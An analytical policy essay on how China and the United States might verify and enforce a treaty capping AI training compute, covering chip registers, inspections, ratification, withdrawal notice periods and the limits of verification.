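China could impose a cap on Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent in weeks, judging by how quickly they stopped ordering Nvidia chips. City-owned data centres would take longer, and some would comply and then resume, as the Bitcoin miners did. The bigger worry is that Beijing might deliberately exempt a laboratory. A training run just above 10²⁵ FLOP could escape detection by satellite, but China would have great difficulty hiding one above 10²⁷. China's promise would therefore be much more believable if the limit were 10²⁷ rather than 10²⁵, while the American difficulty with Congress is much the same at either level.

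### The register

The Commerce Department already uses the Defense Production Act to make companies answer surveys about their supply chains, so it could start a register of chips with a survey. Most of the chips belong to a few cloud companies that know exactly what they own. A survey answer goes out of date when the owner sells or moves the chips, so a permanent register would need regular updates. A register with those updates and heavy fines would be safer under its own statute.

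China's planners have a head start because their energy reviews should have given them a file on nearly every lawful data centre above the 1,000-chip threshold. They would still have to find out what hardware each data centre contains.

Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Even 100,000 is enough for about 30 training runs of 10²⁵ FLOP at once. Companies that hold smuggled chips won't want to declare them, and officials who helped to get them won't want to ask about them. American investigators could compare a Chinese register with the sales records of Nvidia and the firms that build its servers, but they have no such records for Huawei's chips, which are a growing share of the Chinese total.

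An amnesty might help. More Chinese owners would register their chips if the agreement protected them from American penalties and didn't require them to say where they got the chips. The United States would be rewarding people who broke its export laws, which would be very unpopular in Congress, but it would learn where the chips are.

Some of the necessary checks may be ready soon. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) examines methods that officials could introduce in about a year to verify where exported chips are, who is using them and what for. The Commerce Department, exporters or accredited auditors could do the checking. Avellar and Grunewald designed these methods for export controls and think they could also help monitor an international agreement. The methods would be more useful for checking American chips abroad than for checking chips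 made by China.

### Protecting Beijing from Congress

An agreement could specify that it takes effect only once both countries have domestic rules in place. China would then not have to restrict its companies while an American bill was still in committee. The United States would benefit if the agreement also required both countries to publish their rules, because Beijing would have to issue a regulation that Americans could read and could not rely on instructions by telephone alone.

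The risk is that the agreement never takes effect. The nuclear test-ban treaty needs ratification by 44 named countries and is still not in force 30 years after it opened for signature. A compute agreement would need ratification by only two countries, but either could delay it. In the meantime, companies would rush to finish their largest training runs. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues partly addresses this by limiting further training of an older model to 10²³ FLOP, though the company would keep the model.

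Delay also favours the country that is ahead. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, puts the American lead over China at about seven months. If the agreement expired after, say, 18 months unless both countries had rules in place, an American president could not keep taking credit for signing it indefinitely while the companies carried on training.

Beijing could also insist on an act of Congress instead of a president's promise, because the next president could revoke an order in a day but would need Congress to repeal a law. The president would have to make concessions to senators to pass the law, and American companies might still be bound by it after China had stopped complying.

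China can't offer a comparable law in return, because its leaders control the legislature and a statute would restrain them very little. It could offer inspectors better access to its data centres, which would be more useful to the United States than a Chinese statute. Each country would then be giving what the other most needs to see, even though the trade would look unequal on paper, with the United States passing a law and China admitting inspectors.

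### Small steps in parallel

Governments that don't trust each other can start with steps so small that neither loses much if the other stops. China and the United States already do this in trade. Wu (2026) reports in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* that in September the two countries confirmed a pledge to cut tariffs on roughly $30 billion of each other's goods and extended their trade truce by two months. The short extension lets each country see what the other does before the next renewal.

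An agreement on compute could begin with a single exchange of lists of the largest data centres, followed by summaries of training runs and then visits to one site in each country. Scher and colleagues include something like this in the second of their six stages, in which the two governments would confidentially tell each other once a year where their data centres are and how much capacity they have. A US president could probably take most of these steps without Congress.

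Even a small step needs a single text that both governments accept. The White House and the Chinese State Council described the September understanding on AI in separate statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House said that the next exchange would occur "by November 2026", and the State Council said "in November 2026". That difference will not cause a dispute, but different definitions of a training run could.

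A gradual approach takes a long time and reveals little about what either country would do once keeping a promise began to harm its interests. A government that doesn't want a cap can take small steps for years without ever reaching one. For now, delay suits the United States more than China because the United States has a lead to protect, though companies in both countries would welcome it.

### Finding hidden breaches

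In China, inspectors from Beijing should replace reports from provinces. Local officials understated air pollution until automatic monitors replaced their reports, and a mayor who has borrowed money to build a data centre has at least as much reason to misreport its computing power. Central inspection would require staff and reduce local goodwill, but it would take less work than the air campaign because a few hundred large computing sites are easier to visit than every factory in northern China. Central inspection would also make China's reports more useful to Washington, and Beijing could no longer blame a breach on a province that had misled it.

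But central inspectors can't catch a breach that the central government ordered. To detect one, Americans would need access to the sites themselves. The MIRI draft lets a country request a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site, with access within 24 hours and up to 20 inspections a year in each country. But an executive council must approve each inspection by consensus, and its only initial members are the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of itself.

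Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote to stop it. If the United States and China were the only council members, an inspection would go ahead unless both objected. American companies would dislike this rule as much as Chinese generals would, because inspectors might see trade secrets. Inspections in the United States would also need the warrant procedure that American law requires. Overall, the rule would favour the United States, because Beijing has other ways to learn about American breaches.

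Governments could also register the largest sites first. Scher and colleagues propose registering clusters above 10,000 H100s on the first day, above 1,000 by day 10, above 100 by day 100, and the rest, down to 16, within two years. They assume that governments have already spent months tracking the chips. A few facilities hold most of the world's AI chips, so starting with large sites covers most chips quickly. It probably also puts more American than Chinese compute under inspection at first, which favours China.

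The cap on a training run has to match the register's size threshold for clusters. A hidden cluster of just under 10,000 H100s, running at 40% of full speed, would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about a month, 10²⁶ in nearly ten months and 10²⁷ in about eight years. The table shows which threshold suits each cap if a secret run must take about eight years.

| Cap on training runs | Register clusters down to | When the MIRI timetable gets there |
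|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 10,000 H100s | day 1 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 1,000 H100s | day 10 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 100 H100s | day 100 |

The order of the stages would still make sense even if each took far longer than the draft allows. The countries could begin with a cap of 10²⁷ and lower it as the register became more complete. However, the table assumes that a cheater uses one cluster. Engineers are learning to train one model across many small sites, and if they succeed, each cap will need a more thorough register than the table shows.

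### If one side stops

Automatic suspension would release each country from its cap if the other stopped complying. This would matter more to the United States, because its companies would otherwise have to wait for Congress to repeal the cap, while Chinese leaders could lift theirs with an instruction.

If a president could suspend the cap by declaring that China had cheated, the cap would last only as long as presidents wanted it to. A missed report or a refused inspection would be a better trigger, because both sides can see whether it has happened. But a clerical failure or a diplomatic quarrel could then end the whole agreement. Suspension could therefore come in stages: a warning, then a higher cap, and only later no cap.

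New START, the last nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, shows that an agreement can partly break down without failing completely. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 and the two countries stopped sending each other data, but both said they would respect the limits on warheads until the treaty expired.

If a compute cap ended suddenly, the country with more chips, currently the United States, would gain more from being free to use them. This gives China a reason not to trigger a suspension, but it does nothing about a breach that nobody has found.

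### How much notice to give

Finke's paper is about how an agreement to limit AI should end. It assumes a cap on training compute that binds China and the members of NATO, while a few countries outside the agreement can still build advanced AI. Finke looked at eight arms-control and environmental regimes and found that none sets conditions that would void the treaty entirely. They mostly deal with a country that wants to leave early.

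Finke recommends a term of five years. During that time a new organisation would work out the conditions under which governments could safely relax the cap. These would cover AI systems that escape control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the signatories can't agree on the conditions, they can extend the agreement by two years or end it. A country could also leave earlier because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice.

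The four-month notice period is based on construction times. Finke imagines a country outside the agreement that was well behind but has now bought enough chips for a training run at the limit and is starting to build a data centre. The signatories need to be free of the cap before that country catches up. The fastest planned gigawatt-scale site would take 12 months to build, but a company had already finished one frontier facility in about four. A signatory that gave notice when construction began would be free of the cap at about the time the data centre opened.

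Four months is fairly short notice for withdrawing from an international agreement. It falls at the 28th percentile of notice periods in the 86 agreements that Koremenos and Nau analysed in *Exit, No Exit* (2010). Finke would leave out the right to withdraw if no outside country had a realistic chance of catching up.

Finke's reasoning fits a high cap better than a low one, because it assumes a limit about as large as one American data centre's contribution to a current frontier run. Under a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP, a newcomer would need only about 3,000 H100s and could put them in an existing building, perhaps in weeks. Finke acknowledges that smaller sites might be quicker to build.

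Construction time also matters less between China and the United States, because both already have the chips. Under a cap on training, a company could use 100,000 H100s to answer customers' questions, then switch them to training when the cap ended and pass 10²⁵ FLOP in about three days. Notice of withdrawal would still give the other government time to protest, bargain and prepare its own companies, as long as inspectors stayed on site and the departing country kept to the cap until the last day.

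The MIRI draft is far stricter. It requires 12 months' notice, and during that year the departing country must either move its large chip clusters to approved control elsewhere or permanently disable them. This would strongly discourage leaving, but Congress would probably refuse to join an agreement that the United States could leave only by giving up its AI industry.

A new American president who gave notice on inauguration day could withdraw in late May under Finke's terms, or the following January under the draft's. Both dates fall well within a four-year term, so a notice period can delay a determined president's withdrawal but not prevent it. Longer notice mainly protects China, because the United States is more likely than China to leave openly, and a government that cheats in secret doesn't give notice.

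As the five-year term nears its end, companies would prepare for the cap to lift, by stockpiling chips for instance, and would lobby against renewal. Also, if the operations needed for a given capability keep falling by a factor of three each year, a cap that starts at 10²⁵ operations would have to drop to about 4 × 10²² by the end of the term to hold capability steady. A run of that size takes 16 H100s about ten weeks, so a register with a lower limit of 1,000 chips could not support such a cap.

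### Can inspectors replace trust?

Inspectors can often use physical access to known sites in place of more sophisticated verification methods, most of which need years of research. Scher and Thiergart (2024) point out in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if governments let them in.

Counting chips doesn't show what they have been used for. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a data centre record every job and inspectors verify as many records as they can. The owner then has to show that the remaining chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run. A site with 10,000 H100s can do about 10²⁵ FLOP in a month. If inspectors can account for 90% of that, 10²⁴ FLOP is left unverified each month, and the owner could spread a 10²⁵ FLOP run over ten months without the unverified share ever exceeding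 its usual 10%. Larger sites and lower caps therefore require more complete records.

Software can help sort the jobs. Ansari reports that classifiers have identified AI training at cooperative data centres with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic, but nobody has systematically tested them on operators who disguise their work. A cruder but possibly more reliable method is to divide a site into groups of chips and restrict the connections between them, so that each group can run a model to answer questions but the groups can't efficiently train a large model together. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing technology.

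Meters built into the chips would be better still, but Ansari cites an estimate that developing them would take 18 months to four years, and getting enough of them into use would take another four. At that pace, Finke's five-year agreement would end before the meters were widespread. Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about a secure processor that engineers could add to existing chips. They think it might take less than two years to design and test.

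These methods work only at sites that inspectors know about. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden chips is the first part of enforcement to fail as a cap gets lower, well before inspectors lose control of the declared sites. They add that if governments tracked every new chip from the factory, they would need to search for hidden ones only once, at the start. Nvidia's chips come mainly from one manufacturer in Taiwan, which makes tracking feasible. China would also have to let foreigners into its own chip factories.

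Verification would therefore reassure Washington more than Beijing, because reporters, courts and opposition politicians can't expose a breach in China. Beijing mainly fears that the Senate will fail to pass a bill or that a president will announce a withdrawal. Both would happen in public, and an inspector who can confirm that a company in Texas kept to the cap last month can't prevent either. Finding a breach also doesn't oblige anyone to respond. A government that wants to preserve the agreement may prefer to treat the evidence as inconclusive.

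Some measures could physically stop a country from exceeding the limit after it announced its withdrawal. Scher and colleagues mention switches that would let each country permanently shut off the other's clusters, chips that need regular permission from several countries to keep working, and placing data centres in third countries that could seize them. They left all of these out of their draft. A president who asked Congress to let Beijing switch off Amazon's data centres would almost certainly lose the vote, and Chinese leaders would be no more willing to give Washington the same power. In a war, or if a hacker gained control of it, such a switch could also shut down services unrelated to training.
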